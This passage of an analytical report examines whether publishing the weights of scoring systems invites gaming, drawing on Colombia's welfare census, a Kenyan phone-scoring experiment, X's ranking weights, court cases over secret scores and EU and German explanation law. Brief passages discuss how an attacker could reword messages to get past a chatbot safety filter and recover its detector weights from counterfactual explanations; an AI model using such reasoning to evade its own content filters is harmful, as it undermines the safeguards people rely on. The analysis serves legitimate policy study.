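By a rough calculation, someone lowered the scores of about three million people, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. This cost about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover acknowledge that some of these changes may have done good, if they helped poor people the formula had missed. But if officials chose people for their votes, the money probably went to the wrong families.

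In 2003, Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Cheating continued despite the secrecy. A later study that Camacho and Conover cite found that individuals manipulated the second census.

Supporters of secrecy can fairly cite this case, although the government gave the formula to operators, who could change the answers, and not to the public. Camacho and Conover needed the formula to recalculate the scores and rule out other explanations. If journalists had also had it, along with anonymised records, they might have noticed the 45,000 identical scores years earlier.

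### Phone use in Kenya

Many lending apps in Kenya decide whom to lend to by scoring how people use their phones. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested what happens to such a score when people learn the rule. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they built an app that paid people according to what it inferred about them. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who let the app record when they called and texted, but not what they said.

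The experimenters first measured how hard each signal was to change by paying people to do more of one activity for a week. For each extra US cent per text, people sent about 25 more texts. For each extra cent per person phoned during working hours, they phoned an average of only 0.5 more people. The experimenters estimated that changing the number of outgoing calls cost about 17 times as much as changing the number of outgoing texts by the same amount.

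Later, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings, roughly $10, if it classified them as high earners. Some participants learned only the target and the reward. Others also saw the weights and had a calculator that showed how much they would earn for different amounts of calling and texting. The experimenters never gave the secret version of a target to someone who had already seen its weights.

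The ordinary rule for income, which software had fitted to people's normal behaviour, was

payment = fixed amount + 0.625¢ × calls made − 0.395¢ × texts sent + 0.065¢ × texts received

People who did not know the rule guessed badly. On average, they made about seven fewer calls a week than in weeks without a reward and sent 14 more texts, which lowered their pay. Those who saw the weights made 12 more calls and sent 16 fewer texts, as the rule encouraged. However, behaviour varied so much between people that none of these changes is statistically significant.

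Björkegren and colleagues also designed a second rule that allowed for how people would change their behavior once they knew the rule. It reduced the penalty for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107 cents, dropped texts received and added a small penalty for texts sent in the evening. It barely changed the weight on calls, which are harder to manipulate. The equivalent in the school example from the strategic classification models would be moving weight from books to exam marks.

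The experimenters judged each rule by the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them, using a measure that counts large errors more heavily. These are the combined results for three targets, namely income, score on a reasoning test and overall phone activity:

| Situation | Ordinary rule | Manipulation-resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reward | $3.70 | $3.75 |
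| Reward, rule secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Reward, rule disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 per cent. But an owner who expected to disclose a rule could switch to the resistant one first. Björkegren and colleagues therefore compare a secret ordinary rule with a disclosed resistant rule, and estimate that transparency raises error by at most about 8 per cent.

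That estimate makes transparency look somewhat better than it should, because the resistant rule also did better than the ordinary one when both were secret. The resistant rule would have an error of $3.80 if kept secret, and disclosing it would raise that error by 13 per cent. Even so, the resistant rule avoided a good part of the error that disclosure would otherwise have added.

These figures may also be imprecise. At the ordinary rule's weights, the average change in behaviour among people who saw the income rule was worth only about 13 cents a week. Either a few people changed their habits a lot, or something other than gaming caused much of the extra error. For income alone, the ordinary rule's error was $3.24 when people were trying to fool a secret rule and $3.55 when nobody had a reason to try. The error should have been higher when people were trying to fool the rule, but it was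 31 cents lower. That gap is as large as the estimated cost of transparency, so the estimate is uncertain too.

The rules were also poor even before they were disclosed. The three signals explained about 2 per cent of the variation in income and less than half of 1 per cent of the variation in reasoning scores. They explained much more of the variation in phone activity, but that target was itself a summary of the phone data. Publishing a more accurate score could do more damage because it has more accuracy to lose, or less damage if its signals are harder to change.

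Björkegren and colleagues estimate that participants at the 90th percentile of ability to game the rules found it 2.5 times as easy as those at the 10th, and that people who said they had advanced technical skills found it about 10 per cent easier. This supports Bambauer and Zarsky's worry that gaming favours some people over others.

Paying people to change one signal at a time reveals which signals are easy to manipulate without revealing how much any of them counts. The method is therefore useful to an owner who has not yet decided whether to disclose a rule. Even a trial disclosure to a few customers could be irreversible, since they might tell everyone else. Björkegren and colleagues used such measurements to predict a 4 per cent loss from transparency, half of what they later found. They also asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond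 to the payments. These people generally overestimated how easy the signals were to change, but they had a fairly good idea of which were harder than others (the correlation between guessed and measured difficulty was 0.75).

### Ranking weights on X

X, then called Twitter, published in 2023 the weights of the ranking system that chooses posts for each user's "For You" feed. Although the system is not a safety filter, its score is a weighted sum, and people who want an audience have a reason to game it.

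In the first version Twitter released, a like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets and a reply that the author answered as 75, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from New York University's CSMaP research centre. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* reported that Twitter soon halved the weight of a reply to 13.5. The company was more cautious about its safety classifiers, which look for posts that break its rules. Narayanan noted for the Knight First Amendment Institute that it withheld even the code for training most of them because it feared gaming. He thought it was too early to tell whether the release would make the ranking easier to game.

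X released the code of a new ranking system in January 2026. Its owner, Elon Musk, had promised to publish an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that the company left out the weights this time "for security reasons". People still offered advice on how to rank well. A post claiming that X would reward conversation got more than 350,000 views, while other posts recommended video or sticking to one subject. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released.

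In July, Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to let outsiders check that it matched the running system (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). X published the working weights on 13 August (Antipov, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, 2026). A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying a post's link 20 and reporting a post −234, according to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted analysis of the code. A reply was therefore worth 10 likes, down from 54 in the first 2023 version.

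On the day of the release, Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told readers that sharing a link was worth 40 times as much as a like and that people who still tried to get likes were "invisible". The figure of 40 is right, but it doesn't mean that one copied link earns a post as much as 40 likes. As JOPR explains, a neural network first predicts how likely a particular viewer is to take each action, and the system multiplies those probabilities by the weights. Suppose it gives a viewer a 10 per cent chance of liking a post, a 1 per cent chance of replying and a 0.01 per cent chance of reporting it. These three actions contribute

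0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001 = 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023 = 0.077

A reply has ten times the weight of a like, but the two contribute equally here because replies are rarer. A writer who persuades a friend to copy her link does not gain 20 points. To benefit much, she has to get the network to predict that many other viewers will copy it too, which is harder. The published weights are therefore less useful for gaming the system than they look, and the network that makes the predictions is much harder to interpret.

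X can also respond to gaming. Mick, a user who reads each release with an AI model, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by early December 2026 X had created labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to the published description of one label, the system does not count predicted replies when ranking such a post. Mick thinks the labels already affect the ranking, but he could not confirm it because one of the switches is missing from the public code.

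The weights keep changing. Mick reports that the penalty for "not interested" grew from 43.2 in August to 55.72 in December. The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79. Someone who looked only at the raw penalty would have thought the system had become harsher.

Social Media Today reports that, as part of the August release, X also launched a tool that shows users the labels on their accounts or posts that might limit their reach. For someone who wants to know why nobody sees her posts, a label on her own account is more useful than the weight the ranking system gives to replies in general.

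No one seems to have published a measurement of how much the disclosures of 2023 or 2026 increased gaming on X. The large amount of advice shows that people wanted to game the ranking, but not that they succeeded. A post that begs for replies doesn't prove that publication caused the begging either. Hutchinson (2026), in *X updates its engagement bait detection*, reported in July, while the weights were still secret, that X was using its AI system Grok to find accounts that solicited engagement and remove them from its revenue-sharing programme.

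If publication encourages gaming, posts asking people to copy a link should have become more common after 13 August, compared with posts asking for likes. A researcher with a large sample could test this by counting both kinds each week and checking whether the link posts gained more views than similar posts without the request. The new labels make the later weeks harder to interpret, but they arrived about three months after the weights.

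### When a better score reflects a real change

None of these cases shows much improvement, because people had little opportunity to improve by changing the signals. Recording a brick house as wooden does not make the family poorer, and making more phone calls does not raise anyone's income. Björkegren and colleagues deliberately left improvement out of their model.

A more promising example comes from a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, where one of the five most common reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts was to qualify for a larger loan. A borrower who keeps her savings in the account can draw on them when a payment is due, which makes her a safer customer, but one who withdraws everything as soon as the loan arrives has only gamed the score. The survey does not show which happened more often, but a lender could tell from the account balances.

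The same problem affects credit scores in general. Björkegren and colleagues found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". That number indicates demand for advice, but some of the advice may be to pay bills on time. A lender could test whether disclosure improves repayment by showing a random half of its borrowers how their scores work, then comparing how often each half misses payments. A rise in scores alone would prove little, since gaming would raise them too.

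On X, even the difference between gaming and improvement is unclear. A writer who learns that replies count for more than likes may ask her readers a better question, or she may end every post with "Agree?". Both can bring replies, and X has to decide which it meant to reward.

### Why the outcomes differed

| Case | Who learned the rule | How hard the signals were to change | Whether anyone could check |
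|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Municipal officials | Very easy for anyone who controlled the data entry | Yes, by visiting the house again |
| Kenya | Participants chosen at random | Easy for texts, harder for calls | The app recorded real behaviour but not the reason for it |
| X | Everyone | Easy to ask for a reply, harder to make the network expect many | X can label posts that ask for replies or shares |

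The most restricted disclosure, to officials in Colombia, did the clearest damage. These officials were a small group compared with the public, but they could change the information the program received without any change in the families' circumstances. An owner who discloses weights to selected people should therefore consider what each of them can alter. A caseworker who knows the weights and enters the answers is a bigger risk than an outside researcher who knows the weights but cannot change the records.

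Cheating was also easier in Colombia, where officials only had to report something false, than in Kenya, where people who wanted to look richer had to make the calls. False reports are common when a score relies on what people say about themselves. Björkegren and colleagues cite an Indonesian experiment in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey. SCHUFA, by contrast, gets the age of a bank account from the bank, so customers who know how points are awarded cannot simply claim to have had an account for 20 years.

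Checking works well against false reports. Colombia could have sent independent inspectors to a random sample of homes, and a search for duplicate answers would have found the worst cases without any visits. Such checks protect a score whether or not its formula is secret. They do not help when people have really changed their behaviour, as in Kenya, because the records are accurate. When that happens, the score's owner has to give less weight to whatever is easy to change.

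People can also learn an unpublished rule from experience. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study in Chile which found that stricter enforcement of a ban on selling an endangered fish could backfire, because vendors learned how the inspections worked and got better at avoiding them. Those vendors would have learned less from a published inspection rule than someone who had never been inspected.

COMPAS resembles the Colombian score in that staff enter its data by hand and a false entry could change the result. Independent checks on those entries would protect against this better than hiding the weights from the prisoner. The chatbot filter is closer to the Kenyan app, because an attacker who rewords a message has really changed it and there is no false statement to uncover. Rewording is even easier than sending fewer texts, so the 8 per cent loss from transparency in Kenya probably understates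 the loss for a filter that relies heavily on wording.

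## What courts and investigators found inside secret scores

Camacho and Conover needed Colombia's formula to show that officials were falsifying answers. Lawyers and journalists elsewhere have investigated secret scores to look for design mistakes. Their cases are the best evidence on whether examining how a score is calculated uncovers faults that could not be found from its results.

### Idaho's disability budgets

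Idaho pays for care that lets about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. Each year an assessor records how much help a person needs with things such as eating and using the toilet, and enters the answers into a computer form. The software starts from a fixed amount and adds or subtracts money for each answer. The total caps what the state will spend on that person's services. For one woman in 2011, the calculation included

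$24,476.75 (fixed amount) − $3,190.68 (age) + $8,881.87 (living situation) = $30,167.94

The state had changed this formula in July 2011. According to *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), a Ninth Circuit appeal ruling in the lawsuit that followed, the state changed the weights, cut the fixed amount from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, and stopped counting the need for help with mobility. The new formula also added money for a person's living situation, which could offset the lower fixed amount, but many budgets fell. The state sent letters with the new figure but no reason for it.

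In *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023), Eppink told a US Senate committee that the budget of one of his legal-aid clients had dropped from $52,000 to $34,000. When he wrote to ask Idaho how it had worked out the figures, the state's lawyers replied that the system was a "trade secret", although the state had no obvious competitor.

Eppink's clients sued in January 2012, and within weeks a federal court ordered the state to hand over the system, a set of formulas in the hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet. The formulas alone did not explain the cuts. Officials testified that budgets had fallen after the department re-ran its statistics, but none could say why some people had lost so much, and each named a colleague who might know. The lawyers spent more than $40,000 on three experts to find out how the department had arrived at its numbers.

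The experts found serious faults in the data. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the department started with 3,512 people's records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. About 30 per cent of the rest had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, and one record gave a budget of $24 million. The software could use only 733 records. The judge put the unused share at 66 per cent, which excludes the first 1,300; including them raises it to 79 per cent. One region had far fewer usable records than its size warranted, apparently because it had changed how it kept them.

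The department argued that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. The main problem, though, is that a large enough sample can still be skewed if one region's records are more likely to be missing. Judge Lynn Winmill added that so many known errors suggested there were others nobody had noticed.

Department staff estimated that the formula set budgets too low for 10 to 15 per cent of people, which meant hundreds of people, but they had never counted them. When the department had earlier let staff reconsider individual budgets, they raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed. People with inadequate budgets were presumably more likely to get a review, so the share of all budgets that were too low was probably smaller. The department pointed out that the average person spent less than their budget allowed, but Winmill replied that hundreds of others could still have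 too little.

In March 2016 he ruled that the formula was unreliable enough to violate due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. He ordered the department to improve the formula, test it regularly, write down what people had to prove to get a higher budget, and make sure that everyone who appealed had a competent helper. Without such help, many people in the programme would have gained little from a published formula. Almost 39 per cent had no legal guardian, and one care coordinator said that most of her clients could not read the letter announcing their budget.

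Under a partial settlement, participants and the public gained the right to inspect and copy the state's budget methods and data. An earlier court order had stopped the cuts, restoring more than $16 million in assistance according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults*.

### The booklet and the manual

Some of the answers used in Idaho's formula came from a commercial test with a 20-page booklet. Assessors copied scores by hand from 13 of its pages and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state let people look at the booklet but not copy it or use it at an appeal hearing. The booklet's publisher feared losing sales and feared that people would learn which answers led to a higher score.

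Winmill decided that the risk of someone wrongly losing care outweighed both concerns. He thought the state could largely address them by releasing only the pages a person needed for an appeal, under a confidentiality order. Cofone and Strandburg recommend much the same arrangement when full publication would do harm.

The state then had to replace the whole system and chose another commercial assessment. Its publisher refused to let participants see the manual that assessors follow, although it sold copies for $130. The ACLU of Idaho reports that a magistrate judge said withholding the manual even during appeals "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again.

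Eppink blames the state for choosing a second black box after losing in court over the first. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho was less critical of the state about that choice. A working group that included the participants' lawyers had considered the assessment, and nobody seems to have thought about the manual until later. Judge Winmill still held the department in contempt, because it had decided on its own to delay the new system and had missed a June 2022 deadline.

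When the judge ruled in March 2025, nine years after finding the old formula unconstitutional, Idaho still had no replacement. Its settlement with the participants let them use a budget from before the disputed formula if that was higher. In 2026, News From The States reported on a bill to cut payments to care providers by $21.8 million. Some Idaho lawmakers justified the cut by saying the state had raised those payments in 2022 partly for a new budget tool that was never used.

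### Teachers who could not check their scores

The Houston school district told teachers how much each part of their appraisal counted. In 2014–15, classroom practice made up 50 per cent, students' test results 30 per cent and professional conduct 20 per cent. But SAS, a software company, used a secret method to turn those test results into a score for each teacher.

SAS compared the progress of a teacher's students with the state average and divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in that difference. A teacher who scored −1.99 was rated "below" average and one who scored −2.01 "well below", though the two scores were practically the same. The label mattered because the district used these scores to class teachers as ineffective and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of those teachers.

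The teachers' union sued the district. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), SAS would not show its software to the teachers or even the district, and the district never checked the scores it received. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still could not reproduce the scores.

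Mistakes were also hard to correct. The district told teachers that changing one teacher's information would mean paying to reanalyze the whole district, which might alter everyone else's score. A teacher would therefore have needed the data behind all the other scores to be sure her own was right.

Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test after their urine samples were destroyed. An appeal court had ruled that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. In May 2017 Smith allowed the teachers' claim about unfair procedure to go ahead for the same reason, but he did not think they were entitled to SAS's trade secrets. If a public agency's secret algorithm was incompatible with due process, he wrote, the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the secrets alone.

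Smith dismissed the teachers' other claims. They had argued that the scores were volatile and biased against teachers of certain types and sizes of class, but he held that even if this was true, the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had accepted that good evidence linked the scores to teachers' effect on test results. The case established that neither the teachers nor their employer could check whether the scores were right, but it didn't establish that the scores were wrong.

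The district had stopped using SAS's scores in 2016. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reported in October 2017 that the district had settled the lawsuit after Smith's ruling. Under the main term, which the national teachers' union AFT announced, the district would not dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they could not independently test.

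One of the teachers' complaints concerned the district's disclosed weights. They said the district pressed supervisors to match their ratings of classroom practice to the test scores. The district denied this, and the court did not resolve it. If the teachers were right, test results counted for much more than the stated 30 per cent, and for as much as 80 per cent if supervisors copied them. Anyone with the supervisors' ratings and the test scores could have looked for this pattern without seeing SAS's code.

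### COMPAS in a Wisconsin courtroom

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included a COMPAS assessment that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The report also included a caution that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison, or for how long. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history on supervision and the risk assessment. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

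Loomis appealed, arguing in part that he could not challenge the accuracy of a secret formula. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) quotes his expert witness as saying that the sentencing judge did not even know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

The justices unanimously upheld the sentence. They reasoned that the score had not been decisive, because the judge had other grounds and said he would have passed the same sentence without it. But they limited how courts could use COMPAS in future. A score must now come with several warnings, according to the legal-technology company CloudNine, including that its maker has kept the weighting of factors secret and that no study had tested the score on Wisconsin's population. The court also acknowledged concerns about how the score's risk factors correlate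 with race, according to ProPublica, whose own study had helped raise them.

These warnings may make a judge more cautious, but they don't explain how to adjust for what she cannot see. The judge in Loomis's case cited Loomis's history and his risk score as separate reasons, but COMPAS draws on the defendant's criminal file, so the judge may have counted the same history twice. He would have needed the weights to know how much of the score came from that history.

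The main public argument about whether COMPAS is biased did not depend on its weights. ProPublica compared people's scores with what they later did. According to a summary by Lighthouse Reports, another investigative newsroom, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled high risk, while white defendants were almost twice as likely to be wrongly labelled low risk.

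A defender of such a score can answer that its labels mean the same thing for everyone, but it can still wrongly label a larger share of one group as high risk. Suppose that in two groups of 1,000 people each, 70 per cent of those labelled high risk reoffend and 20 per cent of those labelled low risk do. If half of the first group reoffend, the score must have labelled 600 people in that group high risk, including 180 of the 500 who do not reoffend (36 per cent). If 30 per cent of the second group reoffend, it must have labelled 200 people high risk, including 60 of the 700 who do not reoffend (9 per cent).

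The labels are equally reliable in both groups, but a harmless person in the first group is four times as likely to be mislabeled. Even if the weights were published, people would still have to decide which kind of equality matters more. The weights would help them work out which factors produce the gap and whether the score could do without those factors.

### Welfare models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

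From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their estimated risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. Some had to send in bank statements, while others had home visits where inspectors reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

Lighthouse Reports (2023) sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries to find out how such models work. Only Rotterdam, out of dozens of cities, handed over a full model. It first released the code used to build the model, some evaluations and a list of the 315 inputs with their relative importance. After months of negotiation, it also released the trained model.

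The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts instead. The file with the charts turned out to include the underlying records, without names. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out that the public did not get a full picture of the model until six years after it was introduced.

The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, so it had no short list of weights. A list of each input's importance does not normally show whether that input raises or lowers a score. To test the effect of gender, the journalists made two copies of the records, set everyone's gender to male in one and female in the other, and ran both through the model. Since nothing else differed, any gap between a person's two scores had to come from gender.

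They also compared the scores of the actual men and women in the data to detect the effect of any proxies for gender among the other inputs.

Lighthouse Reports found that the model was harsher on women, parents and young people, and on people with roommates, money troubles or drug problems. Poor Dutch skills also raised a person's score, and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination based on origin. Some inputs were caseworkers' opinions, including remarks on people's appearance.

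The journalists could not test whether these groups broke the rules more often, because the city would not release results for individuals. The records they used also came from people the city had already investigated, who were not typical of all recipients. Their evidence therefore shows that the model treated groups differently, but not how often it was wrong about each one.

People could tell the model was inaccurate without having access to it. The city's own evaluation had found it only 50 per cent better than picking people at random. If random checks found problems in 20 out of 100 cases, for example, the model's choices would have found them in 30. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at Rotterdam's performance figures for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That slightly understates its accuracy, since it would find ten extra cases in every 100,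 but 70 of the 100 people would still have been investigated for nothing.

Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, before the journalists got access to it. The Rainforest Journalism Fund attributes this to a warning from outside auditors that some of the data could lead to biased results. The auditors also found that citizens could not tell whether the model had flagged them, despite European rights to an explanation of automated decisions. The city says that its internal assessments uncovered a bias it could not remove. Access to the model later let the journalists explain the fault in far more detail.

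Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems with Smart Check, a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. According to Lighthouse Reports, the city spent years trying to make the model unbiased and was unusually open about the work. During development, staff found that the model wrongly flagged some groups more than others, and they corrected for it. When the model scored real applications in a pilot, a different bias appeared. The city gave up the model after the pilot. Examining the model more carefully would probably not have prevented the new bias, because error rates depend on who applies as well as on the model's rule.

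### Which access finds which fault

| Fault | What people needed to find it |
|---|---|
| Idaho stopped counting help with mobility | The formula |
| Idaho used only 733 of 3,512 records, with too few from one region | The data, and testimony from the staff who used it |
| Idaho set many budgets too low | Reviews of individual budgets |
| Houston could not correct one teacher's score without rerunning them all | The district's own guidance to teachers |
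| COMPAS gave more false alarms for black defendants | Scores and later offences |
| Rotterdam's model gave a person a higher score for being a woman | The model, and records to run through it |
| Rotterdam's model was only 50 per cent better than chance | The city's evaluation |
| Smart Check was biased in use | A pilot on real applications |

Courts and investigators needed the formula or the model only to find the two faults that concern what a score counts, which people might object to even if the score were accurate. Results or background documents were enough to reveal most of the accuracy problems, which supports Cofone and Strandburg's advice to start with an error profile.

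But owners often had no such profile. Idaho had never counted its inadequate budgets, and Houston had never checked SAS's work. Rotterdam had written code to test whether its model flagged some groups too often, but told the journalists it had never run that code. France's social security agency, CNAF, said it had never audited its model for bias. A duty to publish error rates would at least force owners to calculate them.

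The formula also led to other evidence in Idaho. Once the lawyers had it, they could ask officials under oath where the numbers came from, and they learned that records had been discarded. When the court awarded them $400,234 in fees, the state objected to paying for their investigation of the formula. Winmill rejected the objection because understanding the formula had been crucial to the winning arguments. If Idaho had only put the spreadsheet online, participants could have seen at once that mobility no longer counted, but they would not have learned about the missing records.

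These faults might not have lasted even if lawyers and journalists had never gained access. Rotterdam paused its model after the outside auditors criticized it, before the journalists had it. Houston stopped using its scores before the court ruled, though the teachers' lawsuit was already under way. In Idaho, the lawsuit may have delayed improvements. A manager testified that the department had always meant to test its formula regularly, but had stopped on legal advice while the case continued.

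### Why these cases are not typical

These cases cannot show how often secret scores are sound, because people seldom sue over a score that works. Eppink's clients came to him because their budgets had fallen sharply, and Houston's teachers sued because they could lose their jobs.

Rotterdam is a partial exception. Lighthouse Reports centred its investigation on the city because it cooperated, not because its model looked especially bad. But Rotterdam had already switched off the model, so it had less to lose by releasing it, and the models that other cities refused to release could be better or worse.

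A regulator could get a fairer picture by inspecting secret scores chosen at random. If it inspected 30 and found no serious faults, it could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in ten of all secret scores had a serious fault its inspectors could detect. It could then inspect a random sample of published scores in the same way. If faults were just as common in those, that would be evidence against the claim that publication makes designers more careful.

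## Whether disclosure to courts, regulators and auditors is enough

Most people cannot see the rule behind a secret score, but a judge, regulator or auditor may be able to examine it for them. European law increasingly relies on this arrangement. Some researchers and AI evaluators similarly study confidential data and publish their conclusions. How well this protects other people depends on what the reviewers can see and how much of it they can share.

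### A refused phone contract in Vienna

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a ruling by the European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, concerned a woman known as CK. A phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her finances as too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the rating. The firm went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more than it already had.

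The firm had told CK that certain socio-demographic facts about her had "equal weighting". This disclosed the weights, but CK could do little with them because she did not know how the firm turned each fact into a number. The firm had also sent her a score that showed very good credit, although in the rating behind the refusal it had apparently judged that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the firm had broken the law. CK asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused because it thought the firm had met its duty, even though the firm had told her nothing new since the ruling.

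CK challenged the refusal in a Vienna court, which appointed an expert to work out what information the firm had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. So that she could check that this information was true, the expert also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

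The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the law required. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people have extra rights when a wholly automated decision seriously affects them. The judges ruled that these include a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation is enough. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the firm had used. If her two ratings did differ, the firm also had to explain why.

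Posting source code online is therefore not enough, and an owner cannot refuse to explain a method just because it is complicated. A short points table might be acceptable, since the judges objected to complexity and did not rule out numbers.

They also suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For a short weighted sum, explanations of this kind can give away the whole rule. The message that scored 0.61 in the chatbot filter would have passed if the first detector's reading had been just over 0.02 lower, the second's just over 0.033 lower, or the third's just over 0.05 lower. A signal with a larger weight needs a smaller change, so anyone who has all three figures can calculate

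1/0.02 : 1/0.033 : 1/0.05 ≈ 50 : 30 : 20

which is the ratio of the weights, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An owner that wanted to keep them secret would have to leave some of the figures out or round them heavily, and the explanation would become less useful.

An owner that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret now has to show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the comparison scores that the expert wanted. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would expose a business secret. The judges held that EU law does not allow such a rule, because the authority or court has to weigh each case. Having an authority or court review the information resembles the disclosure through intermediaries that Cofone and Strandburg propose.

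CK's experience is a reason for caution about relying on disclosure to courts and regulators. The city sided with the firm without getting any new information from it, and the Vienna court needed an outside expert to tell it what a proper answer would contain. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for the more than five years between the 2019 decision and the February 2025 ruling, after which the case still had to go back to Vienna.

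### What SCHUFA has to explain

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this ruling to the credit bureau SCHUFA in four judgments on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026), a commentary on a law firm's website, describes one of them. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a letter with a table of the scores it had given to companies over the previous year. Next to each score, it rated types of data, such as past missed payments and the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–". When one bank enquired about him several times, SCHUFA's estimates of the probability that he would pay ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 per cent, and the letter did not explain why.

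An appeal court in Dresden ordered the credit agency SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that most influenced one man's score, and to explain the score's informative value. It did not order SCHUFA to reveal the algorithm. Germany's top civil court set the order aside and sent the case and three others back to Dresden, so SCHUFA formally won. But Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the judges' written reasons reject the company's general claim that explaining how it weighs data would expose a protected algorithm.

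According to those reasons, if a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it arrived at each rating and how it weighed the types of data against one another. A list of data types with plus and minus signs is not enough. SCHUFA must also address obvious puzzles, such as a tenfold difference between scores sent to the same bank, but it does not have to hand over a complex formula. If it claims that a detail is a trade secret, a court or the data protection authority must weigh that claim against the customer's interests.

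The federal judges disagreed with the Dresden court, which had thought it irrelevant whether a score had actually harmed anyone. They held that people have a right to this explanation only if a company relied heavily on the score when it decided whether to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA says that it calculated the "base score", the general figure it told consumers about, only for the consumers themselves and never sent it to companies. If the Dresden court finds that this is true, SCHUFA will not have to explain that score.

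Rejected customers used to find it very hard to prove that a score was decisive. *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* describes how the bank would point to SCHUFA, and SCHUFA would reply that the bank had made the decision. Now a customer only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected to it, decided against the customer at around the same time. Judges will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA can cast doubt on that presumption. Six regional appeal courts had demanded more proof.

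The judges did not accept the objection that banks must by law check customers' finances themselves, because that obligation does not show how far a bank relies on the score in practice. The presumption is sensible because the bank knows why it refused the loan and SCHUFA knows how it calculated the score, but the customer knows neither. SCHUFA can also ask the bank, its client, why it refused the loan.

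The judgments leave a large gap because, as Pfitzer reports, the judges' view is that the GDPR does not entitle people to information about whether a scoring model is scientifically sound. A young man could therefore learn that his short credit history counted heavily against him without learning whether people with short histories miss more payments. He could contest a mistake in his record, but he would have little basis for arguing that the criterion is poor.

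### Germany's new law on scoring

Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, which took effect on 20 November 2026, goes further in several ways. The law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), had published the act that introduced it in May. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), a report by the German parliament's legal affairs committee, gives the wording that the committee recommended in April. Under that wording, a company that calculates such scores has to tell people, if they ask:

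- which of their data and which criteria it used
- how it weighted the categories of criteria, and the individual criteria, that influence the score most strongly
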